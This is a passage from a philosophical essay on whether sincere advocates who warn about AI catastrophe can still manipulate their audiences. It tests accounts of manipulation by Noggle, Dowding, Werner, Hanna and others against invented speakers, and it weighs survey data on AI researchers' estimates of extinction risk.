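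Someone who accepts the trickery account can still consider Ana innocent and treat what Breakey describes as a different fault. But her innocence then depends on her judgement that the failed prediction is irrelevant. That judgement is easy to get wrong, because advocates have a strong incentive to decide that awkward facts are irrelevant. If Ana half suspects that the failed prediction is relevant, her silence is no longer sincere.

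Breakey also makes an exception for settings in which listeners should expect one-sided argument, as they do from lawyers and salespeople. A meeting with a petition on the table seems rather similar, though Breakey thinks expectations are less clear with opinion writers, who have an obvious point of view but no duty to defend it. Ana can reasonably say that nobody comes to such a meeting for a balanced survey. The exception doesn't help Ben much, because his listeners may expect a campaigner to leave out his opponents' arguments but would be surprised to learn that he was leaving out his own opinion. Breakey adds that even recognised advocates should not lie.

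Cleo's slides fail most clearly on attention. They draw people's attention away from what she thinks they should focus on when they think of AI catastrophe. She does a little better if she talks about dependence on software while showing the robots. But she chose the robots because she expects people to remember them, and by her own account that memory will mislead them.

Even if the evening as a whole does Cleo's audience good, that doesn't help her case. They may leave with a better idea of how likely catastrophe is and a worse idea of what it would be like. If the comparative reading let her weigh the benefit against the harm, the benefit might be greater, but a persuader who plants a falsehood has still done so even if she also conveys ten useful facts. Noggle's footnote about faulty steps suggests that he would agree.

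### Reasons and feelings that the persuader shares

Dowding's conditions for persuasion are useful here because they all concern how someone persuades. They rule out giving a reason the persuader rejects, even for a conclusion she believes. They also rule out rousing a fear she doesn't feel, or one she feels for reasons other than the ones she gives.

Noggle's example of breaking this last rule is a politician who fears immigration because immigrants may become citizens and vote for the other party, but who frightens voters by presenting immigrants as potential criminals. The voters come to share his fear of immigration, but not his reason for it. Similarly, Cleo's slides make her audience share her fear of AI, but they are afraid of robots, whereas she is afraid of dependence.

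Ben fails on the reasons as well. He wants people to sign because a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe is intolerable, but they sign because he has told them that catastrophe is certain. He is giving them a premise he believes is false, even though he could agree that it would be an excellent reason to sign if it were true.

Dowding's conditions are so strict that an advocate can fail them without tricking anyone. An atheist might tell a church congregation that, if they believe God has put the earth in their care, they have reason to be cautious about AI. She doesn't accept that reason herself, but she doesn't pretend to. Another advocate might have six good reasons and give only the two her audience will find easiest to follow, even though a different one convinced her. Premise 2 requires only that an advocate think the reasons she gives are good, not that they changed her own mind.

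In *Power and Persuasion* (2015), Dowding calls his conditions strict and says that perhaps no actual persuasion fully meets them. He uses them to judge how manipulative an attempt at persuasion is, not to set a minimum standard of decency. By that measure, the atheist is barely manipulative, if at all. Cleo is much more manipulative, and Ben is probably worse still, because he misrepresents both the danger and his own opinion of it.

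The philosopher Marcia Baron seems to be as strict as Dowding about displays of emotion. Werner reads her as arguing that even a very small amount of dishonesty may make an expression of emotion manipulative. Suppose Ana has given her talk forty times. She still thinks the danger is terrifying, but she no longer feels terrified while giving the talk, and she lets her voice shake at the point where it used to shake by itself.

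Ana sincerely believes that her listeners should be exactly as afraid as they are. But people treat a trembling voice as evidence that the speaker is frightened now, and perhaps that someone so well informed must have good cause to be. Ana knows she is not frightened now. If she is relying on her listeners to think she is, then even the trickery account counts against her, though the false belief is a minor one. If she is just reading an old speech in the tone in which she wrote it, and the audience understands this, it is hard to see any trick.

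If an advocate hides her fear in order to seem objective, her calm is as much a performance as Ana's trembling, and people may infer from it that the danger isn't very serious.

### Stephen Schneider and the scary scenarios

Climate scientists argued about sincerity and methods of persuasion long before AI researchers had much of a public audience. The best-known contribution to that argument is a remark by the American climatologist Stephen Schneider, a prominent advocate of action on global warming. The journalist Jonathan Schell quoted it in *Discover* magazine in October 1989.

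Schneider said that scientists have promised to tell the whole truth and must therefore include all their doubts and caveats. But they are also human beings who would like to make the world better, which in this case meant reducing the risk of disastrous climate change. For that they needed public support, which required media coverage. "So we have to offer up scary scenarios," he said, along with "simplified, dramatic statements" and "little mention of any doubts we might have". He called this a "double ethical bind" that no formula could resolve. Each scientist had to decide on the right balance "between being effective and being honest", and he hoped that would mean "being both".

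Critics have often quoted the passage about scary scenarios without the opening about the whole truth or the final sentence, which makes it read like advice to deceive the public. In 1996 the economist Julian Simon, in the American Physical Society's newsletter, quoted Schneider as saying that scientists "should consider stretching the truth", words that were not in the interview. Schneider protested in the same newsletter that he had been describing a dilemma and had not recommended dishonesty. He said elsewhere that his critics also ignored his ways out of the dilemma. Scientists could use metaphors that conveyed both urgency and uncertainty, and they could back up their short statements with longer articles and books that included the caveats.

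The full text clears Schneider of the cruder charge, because he began by affirming a duty that the shortened versions make him seem to reject, and he said he hoped to be honest. But if scientists have to balance honesty against effectiveness, the two must sometimes conflict, and hoping for both doesn't help them decide what to do when that happens. The remark also doesn't establish that Schneider ever exaggerated anything. To show that, a critic would have to compare a particular public statement with what Schneider believed when he made it.

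Schneider's sincere belief in global warming created the problem he was describing, because a scientist who didn't care about the climate would have had no motive to leave out her doubts.

His three items also differ under a trickery account. A scary scenario is harmless if the scientist thinks it could happen and makes clear how likely she thinks it is. A simplified statement may also be harmless, but making little mention of one's doubts is suspicious, because someone who has a doubt generally thinks it bears on the question.

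The philosopher Stephen John has defended a kind of silence that is easier to justify. According to Breakey, John argues that scientists have no general duty to be open about how science works, because most people have an idealised picture of it. When the "climategate" controversy exposed some of the workings of climate science, people lost confidence in conclusions that were true. Scientists may therefore have reason to hide respectable practices that would look bad to outsiders. Breakey replies that John is proposing rational manipulation by a whole profession, and that the public will trust scientists less if it finds out. Even if John is right, his argument concerns facts that a scientist thinks would mislead people. Schneider was speaking of scientists' own doubts, and a scientist can't justify hiding those by saying that only an ignorant person would take them seriously.

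### Simplifying for a lay audience

Many advocates would say that all this is unfair to anyone who has had to speak in public. They would argue that ordinary listeners have no use for probability distributions and technical caveats, so an advocate who leaves them out is simplifying rather than exaggerating.

This is often right. If Ben thought the chance was between 7 and 14 per cent and told his audience "about one in ten", he would have left something out, but nothing that he thinks should affect whether they sign. Ana may say that an AI system "wants" to avoid being switched off, without explaining what researchers mean by a system's goals, if she thinks this gives people an accurate enough picture for their purposes. Breakey makes a similar allowance. A persuader with limited time who concentrates on the points she considers most important isn't suppressing the rest. Someone writing for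 a general audience can't answer every reader's favourite objection.

He also observes that lack of time eventually stops being an excuse in a long discussion, or after many meetings with the same audience, because the persuader could easily have mentioned what she left out. An omission can therefore be innocent in a ten-minute speech but not in a four-hundred-page book.

Simplification loses detail, but it should not consistently push people's estimates in the direction that suits the speaker. An advocate who rounds 7 per cent up to "one in ten" and 14 per cent up to "one in five" is slanting the figures, because both changes make the danger seem greater. Another test is how she would respond if a listener later asked for the long version. If she had only simplified, she would be happy to give it and the listener's view of the danger would stay much the same, whereas if she had exaggerated,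 she would have to take something back.

Ben would have to take back a lot. He couldn't blame a lack of time, since "there is a one in ten chance" takes about as long to say as "there is no doubt". He might argue that the stakes are enormous, and Breakey allows that suppressing evidence may be justified in rare, urgent and very serious cases. But even if that argument justified manipulating people in an emergency, it wouldn't show that Ben hadn't manipulated them.

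Cleo has a better defense, because nobody can photograph dependence on software, and any picture she chose would be a simplification. A slide of a hospital ward where the staff can't override a computer would leave out nearly everything about how AI catastrophe might happen. But she would still think it pointed people in roughly the right direction, whereas she thinks the robots mislead them.

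## Persuaders who are sincere and wrong

Finn, unlike Ben and Cleo, satisfies premise 2. He describes only what he expects to happen, and he gives his listeners the argument that convinced him. Suppose he misread the scale of a graph, mistook slow progress for fast, and never looked at the graph again. His listeners come away with a false belief and an unjustified fear, and a few of them lose sleep.

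Finn still doesn't count as manipulative by Noggle's persuader-relative standard. Several philosophers think that standard excuses too many people. Most of their examples involve people much nastier than Finn, which makes the examples vivid but makes it harder to tell what they prove about him.

### Racists, cult leaders and narcissists

Jason Hanna's *Libertarian Paternalism, Manipulation, and the Shaping of Preferences* (2015) raises an objection using a racist candidate much like Noggle's sincere racist. Werner cites this case when he remarks that it may seem wrong to clear a racist of manipulation, even one who cares about the people he is frightening and regards them as his fellows. Many people would say that such a candidate manipulates voters whether or not he believes his own speeches.

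The example may be convincing partly because it involves racism, though. "Manipulative" is a term of disapproval, and people readily apply such terms to someone they already despise. A candidate who wrongly but sincerely believes that a dam is about to burst, and who frightens the voters in the valley below it, seems mistaken and perhaps foolish, but not obviously manipulative. Finn is more like this candidate than like the racist.

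Hanna's other example depends less on what the persuader believes. In the passage Dunstan quotes, a cult leader recruits followers with the tactics cults are known for, which seem manipulative but not quite coercive. He sincerely thinks these tactics help recruits see the truth and decide prudently whether to join. Hanna doubts that his sincerity is enough to clear him of manipulation.

Dunstan replies that we should look at the tactics. One of them is "love bombing", a term from the Unification Church for showering newcomers with attention. Members exaggerate their affection so that recruits will trust them quickly. The leader may be sincere about where he is taking people, but he knows the affection is exaggerated and the recruits don't. Dunstan concludes that nobody who understands such a technique can use it without manipulating, so the example is no reason to abandon the persuader's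 standard. This is a good reply, but it works only where there is some pretence, so it doesn't apply to Finn, who isn't pretending.

Werner also describes a persuader who doesn't need to pretend. A racist school principal speaks with elaborate condescension to a student from an oppressed group, because he wants her to fear the power of his own group. He thinks this fear is good for her, since it reminds her of what he considers her place. In a harsher version, he also wants to stop her from thinking clearly, and believes she should obey without thinking. Hanna considers it a paradigm of manipulation to choose a tone of voice that deters someone from thinking for herself. But on Noggle's account the principal doesn't seem to be manipulating the student, because he isn't moving her away from anything he considers ideal for her.

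Egon, another of Werner's inventions, is more extreme. He is sure that the ideal state of mind for other people is whichever one best serves him. He deceives and frightens people as it suits him, and by his own standard he improves them. Werner modelled him on Maria, an "extreme narcissist" in a 2014 chapter by Anne Barnhill. Unlike Egon, Maria has no opinion about what is ideal for others, so she can't be trying to move them away from it.

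A defender of Noggle can answer part of this. Dunstan suggests that the persuader's opinion should settle only how the standards apply, not what they are. Everyone's beliefs should be true and their emotions appropriate, whatever Egon thinks. Egon manipulates when he lies because he knows that the belief he is producing is false. It is harder to show that the principal manipulates, because he may think that fear is the appropriate emotion for the student.

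Few people resemble Egon, but Werner sees him as an extreme case of a mistake almost everyone makes, taking what suits them for what is good for others. Werner objects that the more self-serving a persuader's view of other people's good becomes, the less often Noggle's account classes him as manipulative, when one would expect the opposite. Suppose an executive at an AI company half believes that public alarm about AI is bad for the public. As his shares rise, he comes to believe it completely, and his soothing speeches go from somewhat manipulative to not manipulative at all on Noggle's account. A campaigner whose organisation lives on donations could likewise persuade herself that nobody can be too frightened.

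Werner thinks his best evidence comes from cases where Noggle's account wrongly implies that someone is manipulative. One day the principal, out of professional habit, treats the student with respect and teaches her something, although he still thinks it would be better for her to remain uneducated. On Noggle's account, this seems to be manipulation. Noggle can answer that manipulating someone means *trying* to make her fall short of an ideal, and that the principal is only trying to do his job, even though he regrets the result. That seems right, but it doesn't address the days when the principal fails to treat her with respect.

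### Hidden motives

All these persuaders know what they are trying to do, but Kate Manne's *Non-Machiavellian Manipulation and the Opacity of Motive* (2014) describes someone who doesn't. Joan gives extravagant presents to relatives who largely ignore her. The story makes it plausible that the presents are meant to make the relatives feel guilty, and that this is manipulative, but Joan hides this motive from herself, so she has no conscious intention of making them feel guilty.

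A defender of the persuader-relative standard can say either that only conscious aims count or that Joan's hidden aim counts too. On the first answer, Joan is not manipulating anyone, and people can avoid being manipulative by deceiving themselves about their aims. On the second, she manipulates without being able to tell that she does. The second answer is more plausible, but a defender who accepts it loses one of Noggle's reasons for preferring the persuader's standard, that people can recognise when they are acting manipulatively.

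Advocates have hidden motives like everyone else. They may enjoy being among the few who understand AI or, if they mock the warnings, among the few who stay calm. Finn may never have checked the graph because he was busy, or because he had given up a good job for the cause and would have hated to find he was wrong. In the second case his belief is still sincere in the ordinary sense, but it is less clear that his sincerity should count for much.

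Noggle rejected the audience's standard partly because a persuader can't easily know what it is. As Werner notes, Manne points out that the audience can't easily know the persuader's standard either.

### How much guidance the persuader gets

Because it is difficult to judge others, Noggle suggested that people examine their own motives. Werner argues that Noggle's account gives them too little help even with this, because it asks a conscientious persuader both to be true to her own ideals and to judge what would be ideal for the other person, and these demands can conflict.

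Suppose Ana's audience includes an old woman who has made her peace with death and trusts that God will not let humanity perish, and Ana has to judge how frightened the woman should be. If Ana imagines herself in the woman's position but keeps all her own convictions, she is deciding how frightened she herself should be. If she also takes on all the woman's convictions, she will conclude that the woman needn't be frightened at all, but then she is using the audience's standard, which Noggle rejected. A sensible answer probably lies in between, but the account doesn't explain how Ana could find it.

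Werner also thinks it can be unclear whether a belief is about the other person's good at all. He gives the example of a supposed biography of David Hume that matches nothing in Hume's life and everything in Aretha Franklin's. Readers would doubt that it is about Hume, even if its author sincerely said so. Similarly, the principal's ideas about what is good for his student seem to be about his own wish for power.

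This complaint is a smaller problem for Ana's central claim than for the feelings she hopes to arouse. Whether AI systems are likely to escape human control doesn't depend on who is listening, so she can say what she thinks about that without working out whose ideals to use. The difficulty comes with fear and with what people should want to do about the danger, because both depend partly on what a listener cares about. Even then, Ana can do some of what Werner says a persuader who really cares about others must do. For example, she can bear in mind that she may be wrong, which Finn has not done, and be willing to discuss the listener's own reasons.

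### Judging by the facts or by the evidence

Hanna instead proposes the objective standard that Noggle rejected. By that standard, the racist candidate, the principal and the cult leader are all at fault, whether or not they are sincere.

But an objective standard can mean two things. It can judge beliefs by the facts, or by what the evidence supports. The difference matters for honest mistakes, as four speakers who give the same frightening talk can show. Each entry is the answer to whether the speaker manipulates, supposing that each standard is enough to settle the matter:

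| Speaker | Persuader's own standard | The facts | The evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finn, who is wrong and never checked | no | yes | yes |
| A careful speaker misled by good evidence | no | yes | no |
| A careless speaker who happens to be right | no | no | yes |
| A fraud who disbelieves a true and well-supported warning | yes | no | no |

It is awkward to judge a warning about a risk by what eventually happens. If AI catastrophe never happens, that won't show that a warning of a 10 per cent chance was mistaken, and if it does happen, there may be nobody left to assess Ana's warning. The evidence is a better test, because people can argue about it now.

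The fraud is a problem for both objective versions, because he is trying to trick people and his warning is true only by luck. A broader definition could avoid this by saying that a persuader manipulates if the state of mind he induces is faulty by either his own standard or the evidence. But this would count not only the fraud and Finn as manipulators, but also a great many people who are merely mistaken.

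The main reply to Hanna is that someone can be sincerely wrong without manipulating anyone. A weather forecaster who sincerely predicts a storm hasn't manipulated people if the day turns out fine. Hanna can partly avoid this objection, because he limits manipulation, or at least some kinds of it, to non-rational means that make the target's deliberation worse. But suppose the forecaster shows pictures of drowned houses to persuade people to leave the coast, and the storm then moves out to sea. It would be strange to call her a manipulator if her forecast was sound. If she had misread her instruments, we would call her incompetent, but it isn't clear that we would also call her manipulative.

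Werner, who criticises Noggle's standard, also objects that Hanna's implies one person can manipulate another by moving her towards a state of mind that both sincerely consider ideal, perhaps after long reflection. Suppose two friends have studied AI for years and concluded that it will probably kill everyone. When one loses heart, the other describes the danger vividly, as they have agreed to do for each other. If they are both wrong, Hanna's standard seems to count this as manipulation, even though the friend asked for it. The objection helps Finn less, since his listeners didn't already agree with him and never asked him to frighten them.

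Werner also accepts Noggle's doubt that there is an objective standard for every emotion. People who agree that the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent may still disagree about whether to feel dread or mild concern, and no further fact about AI would settle it. But someone who feels nothing at a one-in-ten chance that everyone will die has made some kind of mistake, and so has someone who is terrified by a one-in-a-billion chance. We could therefore fault a persuader who aims at either extreme by an objective standard, even if no such standard covers the wide range of reactions in between.

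### Self-interest and public policy

Barnhill derives her condition about self-interest from fictional cases. In one, Karl Rove tells President Bush that decisions which look tough will get him re-elected. Bush then invades a country for a selfish reason that Rove knows is disgraceful. Barnhill thinks Rove has only given him advice. But she thinks a nurse who flirts with a stubborn patient until he takes his heart medicine has manipulated him, even though the medicine is good for him. To fit both cases, Barnhill says that manipulation makes people fall short of ideals in ways that *typically* go against their self-interest, or are likely to do so in the circumstances.

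Under her draft definition, Finn isn't manipulative, for the same reason Ana isn't. But the definition published in 2014, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no longer specifies whose ideals count. If the ideals are objective, Finn could count as manipulative, since being terrified of a nonexistent danger is typically bad for people. The self-interest condition therefore doesn't settle his case, which still depends on whose ideals count.

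Noggle later proposed a compromise. According to Werner, Noggle's *Manipulation, Salience, and Nudges* (2018) uses the persuader's standard to decide whether someone is guilty of acting manipulatively, but suggests that an objective standard may be better for questions of public policy. His example is whether to encourage or prohibit the use of nudges by healthcare workers. Under the objective standard, a school deciding whether to show a frightening film about AI would ask whether the fear was warranted, not whether the director felt it.

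Werner objects that this separates the two uses of the word without explaining how they are connected, and that it leaves guilt as hard to detect as before. The first objection is not very serious. A health inspector can close a restaurant for serving dangerous food without accusing the cook of poisoning anyone. But the inspector doesn't need the word "poisoning" to do this, and the school may likewise not need the word "manipulation". It could decide that the film is misleading and likely to upset children for no good reason.

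### Blame and classification

People who defend Finn by saying he meant well may mean that he didn't manipulate anyone, or that he did but deserves less blame. The sincerity defence depends on the first claim. Examples of honest error often support only the second, because "manipulator" sounds like an accusation and we hesitate to accuse someone who meant well.

Noggle thinks manipulation is like theft, which requires a certain state of mind. A man who takes someone else's umbrella because he thinks it is his own has not stolen it. Hanna thinks manipulation is more like making someone ill. A host who serves peanuts to a guest without knowing about her allergy has still made her ill, even if nobody could blame him. Werner reports that Hanna argues against treating culpability as part of the concept of manipulation, and that Manne is at least sympathetic to that view.

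Werner adds that Noggle's account doesn't follow even if manipulation requires a guilty mind. The guilty mind might be only one of several conditions. It might also be something other than knowing that one is leading people astray, such as failing to guard against one's own bias. The comparison with lying doesn't settle the matter either, because some philosophers hold that a lie must be false as well as disbelieved by the speaker.

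Finn's case is therefore open in principle, but on balance he does not seem to trick his audience. The principal wants his student to stop thinking, and the cult leader needs his recruits not to notice that the affection is exaggerated. Finn wants his listeners to follow his argument, and he has shown them all of it, including the graph, so any of them could discover the mistake. He has misled them, much as a teacher who has misunderstood the textbook misleads a class.

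Finn is still to blame for his mistake. He asked strangers to be afraid for their lives, and should have spent the afternoon checking whether they had reason to be. The careful speaker who was misled by good evidence was unlucky and has nothing to apologise for. Finn would also lose his excuse if a listener pointed out the scale on the graph afterwards. If he then gave the same talk the next evening, he would knowingly be using a bad argument. If he refused to look, he might remain sincere, but only because he had deliberately avoided finding out.

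### What AI researchers think the chances are

Finn is wrong by stipulation, but nobody can stipulate that real advocates are wrong. Anyone who wants to judge them by an objective standard therefore needs a view about how likely AI catastrophe is, or at least about what the evidence supports.

The newest large survey of AI researchers on this question comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has run a series of surveys since 2016. It collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading conferences and journals in 2023. About 10 per cent replied, and 1,580 remained in the analysis after the group removed those it had invited by mistake.

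The general question asked for the probability that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", a wording that *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives from the 2023 round. The mean answer in the new survey was 18.3 per cent and the median was 10 per cent, up from 16.2 per cent and 5 per cent in 2023. Across three versions of the question combined, with 1,489 answers, 51 per cent of the researchers gave a probability of at least 10 per cent, and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent.

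Estimates from well-known individuals differ much more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures from below 0.01 per cent, for the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99.9 per cent, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, with Yudkowsky above 95 per cent and Hinton between 10 and 20 per cent. Some of these people are answering different questions, because "doom" can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or something broader.

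The survey's results may be biased in either direction. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part in the previous round. He told Scientific American, for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". If others declined for the same reason, the results may overstate researchers' worries. But Portfolio reports that the survey team thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less. Some of these researchers are very worried. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes a series of interviews with current and former laboratory staff. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind,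 put the chance of extinction at about half. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10 per cent or more, which he called absurdly high. The makers of the series admit that their sample is not representative.

Forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. In the same AI Impacts survey, researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked about automating every *occupation*, they gave a date of 2098, and the survey team could not fully explain the difference. People whose forecasts shift by 56 years with the phrasing probably don't have precise probabilities of extinction in mind either. The survey team also warns that even experts may not be accurate about a risk without precedent.

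Researchers can also give a danger a sizeable probability without worrying about it most. Portfolio mentions another study, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern in answer to an open question. An advocate who quoted only the 10 per cent figure, or a sceptic who quoted only the 3 per cent, would give a poor idea of what researchers think.

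Advocates can also mislead people with the word "catastrophic". *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a three-round survey of 272 experts in late 2025. They judged that 18 of 24 AI risks had a more than 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if business continued as usual. But their examples of a catastrophic outcome were more than a million deaths or more than 100 billion dollars in losses. An advocate who quoted this result beside a picture of an empty planet would mislead people even if she quoted the number correctly.

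### Accusing the other side

If we judge manipulation by the persuader's own standard, the disagreement about AI catastrophe doesn't matter. LeCun may be as sincere as Yudkowsky, and if both are also sincere about their methods of persuasion, neither is manipulating anyone. Even so, at least one of them is giving people a badly mistaken view of the risk, though nobody can yet prove which.

If manipulation is judged by the evidence, an accuser has to show that the state of mind a persuader is trying to produce is unreasonable given that evidence. Researchers are split almost evenly over whether the chance of catastrophe is above or below 10 per cent, so this would be equally hard to show of someone who encourages moderate alarm or moderate calm. Near-certainty in either direction is easier to attack. But a survey counts opinions without weighing the arguments for them, so it is only a weak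 reason to call a view unreasonable that few researchers share it.

The audience's existing beliefs also matter. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* surveyed people at a Harvard event about the danger. Before it began, their mean estimate was already 50.5 per cent, on a slightly different version of the question. They had chosen to attend, so their answers are weak evidence about the general public, but they may be quite like the people who come to hear Ana. If the evidence supports an estimate near the researchers' median of 10 per cent, a speaker who wanted to move such an audience towards it would have to reassure them.

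Agreeing on the odds of catastrophe would not settle what people should want to do. AI Impacts asked researchers which pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, and 34 per cent chose a faster pace, 34 per cent a slower one and 29 per cent the current one. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a newer survey in which more than half of respondents favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. Opinion may have shifted, or the surveys may have asked different people different questions. Either way, a critic can't show that Ana induces a faulty desire just by pointing out that many experts would refuse to sign the petition she wants people to sign.

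An objective standard therefore helps critics less than it seems to. To show that Ana is manipulative by that standard, they would first have to show that she is wrong about AI, and if they could do that, they could simply tell her audience so. Likewise, advocates who accuse sceptics of lulling the public into a false sense of security must first show that the danger is real.

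## Bypass accounts of manipulation

Suppose Ana discovers a sound, too low for anyone to notice, that makes people uneasy. She plays it during her speech and turns it up until her listeners are exactly as afraid as she thinks they should be. On Noggle's account, this seems not to be manipulation, much as a psychologist's use of conditioning as therapy is not, because she has moved people towards the emotion she considers appropriate. But most people would probably say that she manipulated her audience, because she used the sound.

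Bypass accounts explain this reaction. They define manipulation as influence that goes around the audience's reasoning or makes it work worse. *Defining Manipulation* (2025) describes it broadly as a failure to respect the victim's "capacity for reflective and deliberative choice". On these accounts, whether the speech is manipulative depends on how it leads to the signature, not on whether the speaker believes her warning. A hypnotist who sincerely wants people to give up smoking still bypasses their reasoning. Someone who holds a bypass account can therefore reject premise 1 of the sincerity defence without doubting Ana's honesty.

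Philosophers have spelled out the idea in at least four ways, and Ana's ordinary speech, without the sound, does well on some and badly on others.

### Influence that skips deliberation

On the most literal bypass account, influence is manipulative only if it produces behaviour without any input from the target's deliberation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with subliminal advertising as commonly imagined, in which the message "Drink Coke" flashes past too quickly to see and makes the viewer buy one. Real subliminal messages probably have no such power, but they would clearly be manipulative if they did. Moti Gorin gives a more everyday example in *Reasons and the Wrongness of Manipulation*, in which someone who finds his friend's foot-tapping funny plays upbeat music, knowing that her foot will start tapping by itself.

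The philosopher Eric Cave also counts influence that works through unconscious motives as manipulation, though he doesn't claim that all manipulation works this way. In an example Gorin takes from him, a man has grudgingly agreed to go to the theatre. On the way he triggers his companion's compulsion to check the stove, so they turn back and miss the play. She had decided to go, and he has given her no reason to change her mind.

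This version works well for such cases, but it leaves out most of what people call manipulation. It doesn't cover any of the tactics Irving might use on Tonya, since none of them stops her from deliberating. In Gorin's example, a medical researcher needs terminally ill patients for a drug trial. He tells them truthfully that the new drug has serious side effects and that it extends life for twice as long as their present one. He doesn't mention that this means two months instead of one. He manipulates the patients even though his plan depends on their reasoning about what he has told them.

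Ana is not manipulative on this version. Her listeners hear a description, think about it and decide whether to sign, and they are fully aware of the motive she appeals to, their wish not to die. But Ben and Cleo are not manipulative on this version either. Ben's audience reasons sensibly from the certainty he pretends to have. Since the standard clears Ben despite his pretence, the fact that Ana meets it gives little support to the claim that her advocacy is not manipulative.

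### Hidden influence and hidden intentions

A less literal version requires only that the target not notice the influence. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, who write about online technology, argued in 2019 that manipulation is hidden influence. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, quotes them as saying that the target is not conscious of the influence and "couldn't easily become aware of" it by trying to understand what was affecting her decision. They add that if the target sees through the influence, the manipulator has only attempted to manipulate her.

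This view handles framing effects especially well. Patients are far more likely to agree to an operation if they hear that 90 per cent of patients survive it than if they hear that 10 per cent die. A doctor who chooses the first wording for that reason tells no lies and leaves nothing out. But she is relying on a difference that her patients won't notice and would probably think unimportant if they did.

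Klenk also describes a theoretical advantage of the view that manipulation is hidden, though he goes on to reject the view. The advantage is that it separates manipulation from coercion. If the target can see what the manipulator is doing and goes along willingly, it is hard to say what is wrong with the influence. If she sees it and goes along unwillingly, it looks like coercion. Neither description applies when the influence is hidden from her.

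This dilemma is too simple, because people often go along with things half willingly. A man who visits his mother because she sighs on the telephone may know that she sighs to make him come. He resents it, but nobody has forced him. Open guilt trips like this are the standard counterexample to the hidden-influence view, and nagging and peer pressure are others. In a nastier example from Gorin, an employee wants to keep a colleague, a recovering alcoholic, from getting a promotion. He drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and praises the pleasures of being drunk, and he makes no secret of why. She gives in during a stressful period, and he has manipulated her even though he hid nothing.

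Whether Ana's influence is hidden depends on how finely we describe it. Her listeners know that she is trying to frighten them and that she wants them to sign. Afterwards, they could easily explain that they signed because the speech frightened them. They may not realise that picturing the catastrophe also made it seem more likely. But few people know in that much detail how any speech affects them. Someone at a dry lecture may not realise that the number of graphs impressed him more than anything the graphs showed. If influence of this sort counts as hidden, nearly all public speaking is manipulative.

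A more useful question is what would happen if the persuader told her audience what she was doing. Ana could tell her listeners that she was about to describe their deaths because she thought they ought to be afraid, and her speech would lose little of its effect. If she told them about the low sound, they would ask her to turn it off.

Other philosophers think a manipulator must hide her intentions. Radim Bělohrad wrote in 2019 that a manipulator "always projects intentions that differ from her real intentions". Gregory Whitfield (2020), in *On the concept of political manipulation*, argues that liberal thinkers since Locke and Mill have concentrated on protecting citizens from force and also need a clear idea of manipulation. He defines a manipulator as someone who tries to get another person to want or do something other than what she thinks he wants, by methods that "obscure and render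 deniable" her intentions towards him.

This fits Iago better than the hidden-influence view does. Othello can see that Iago is influencing him, but thinks Iago is doing it as a friend. It also fits a flatterer in one of Gorin's examples, who tells his boss that her reorganisation of the company was brilliant. He sincerely thinks so, but he would have said the same if it had been a disaster, because he has had a poor performance review and wants her to like him. She misunderstands why he is praising it.

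An advocate could resemble the flatterer. Suppose Ana's organisation never intended to deliver the petition and only wanted the addresses to ask for donations. She could believe every word of her speech about AI and still manipulate her audience, because they would be mistaken about the purpose of the evening. On this view, sincerity about the danger is not enough, and an advocate must also be open about her purpose. Ana is open about hers, which is to stop the training of more powerful models, as stated in the petition.

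The hidden-intention view has trouble with the same open tactics. When a teenager nags his parents for a new phone, everyone knows what he wants. Whitfield replies that manipulators need only be able to plausibly deny their intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a reason to doubt that this is enough, which is that nagging and peer pressure seem to work, and to count as manipulation, even when the people using them couldn't plausibly deny their intentions.

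### Non-rational influence

Joseph Raz says in *The Morality of Freedom* that coercion interferes with a person's options, whereas manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". One could develop this into the view that influence is manipulative whenever it brings something non-rational into a person's deliberation. This view fits the common idea that manipulation is the opposite of rational persuasion.

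A car commercial described by Gorin is a good example. An office worker sits in a tiny, drab cubicle. Joyful music starts, and suddenly he is driving down a mountain in an SUV with a beautiful woman beside him. Nothing about this is hidden, since everyone knows what commercials are for. But the commercial gives viewers no reason to think the car will free them from the office, and many would have to work more hours there to pay for it.

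But a great deal of harmless influence is non-rational too. Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby pointed out in 2012 that graphic warnings about smoking or texting while driving are not obviously manipulative, even if they tell people nothing new. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds the example of appeals to the Golden Rule. A mother who asks her child how he would like it if someone hit him is appealing more to his feelings than to facts. Similarly, a man who wears a suit to a job interview wants to make a good impression, although wearing a suit once is poor evidence of what he will be like to work with every day. It would be odd to accuse either of them of manipulation.

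A defender of the view could accept that all these cases are manipulation and add that manipulation is often acceptable. But then we would need to know what makes some manipulation wrong, which is roughly the question we started with.

Ana's speech is manipulative on this version, because most of it describes how the people in the room would die, and a description of a death is not evidence that it will happen. But the speaker who described starving children in Rwanda would also be manipulative, as would anyone who puts a warning photograph on a cigarette packet. Raz's word "perverts" suggests a narrower account, since a person can affect how someone reaches a decision without damaging that process.

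### Whether emotion lies outside reason

When critics complain that fear appeals crowd out reasoned deliberation, they may mean that frightened people reason badly. That is a factual claim, and it may be true of some frightened people and not of others. But they may also mean that fear is not a part of reasoning in the first place, so that no emotional appeal can respect the audience's reason. Put as an argument, this second complaint runs:

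1. Influence bypasses people's reason, and is therefore manipulative, if it moves them by something that lies outside reason.
2. Emotions lie outside reason.
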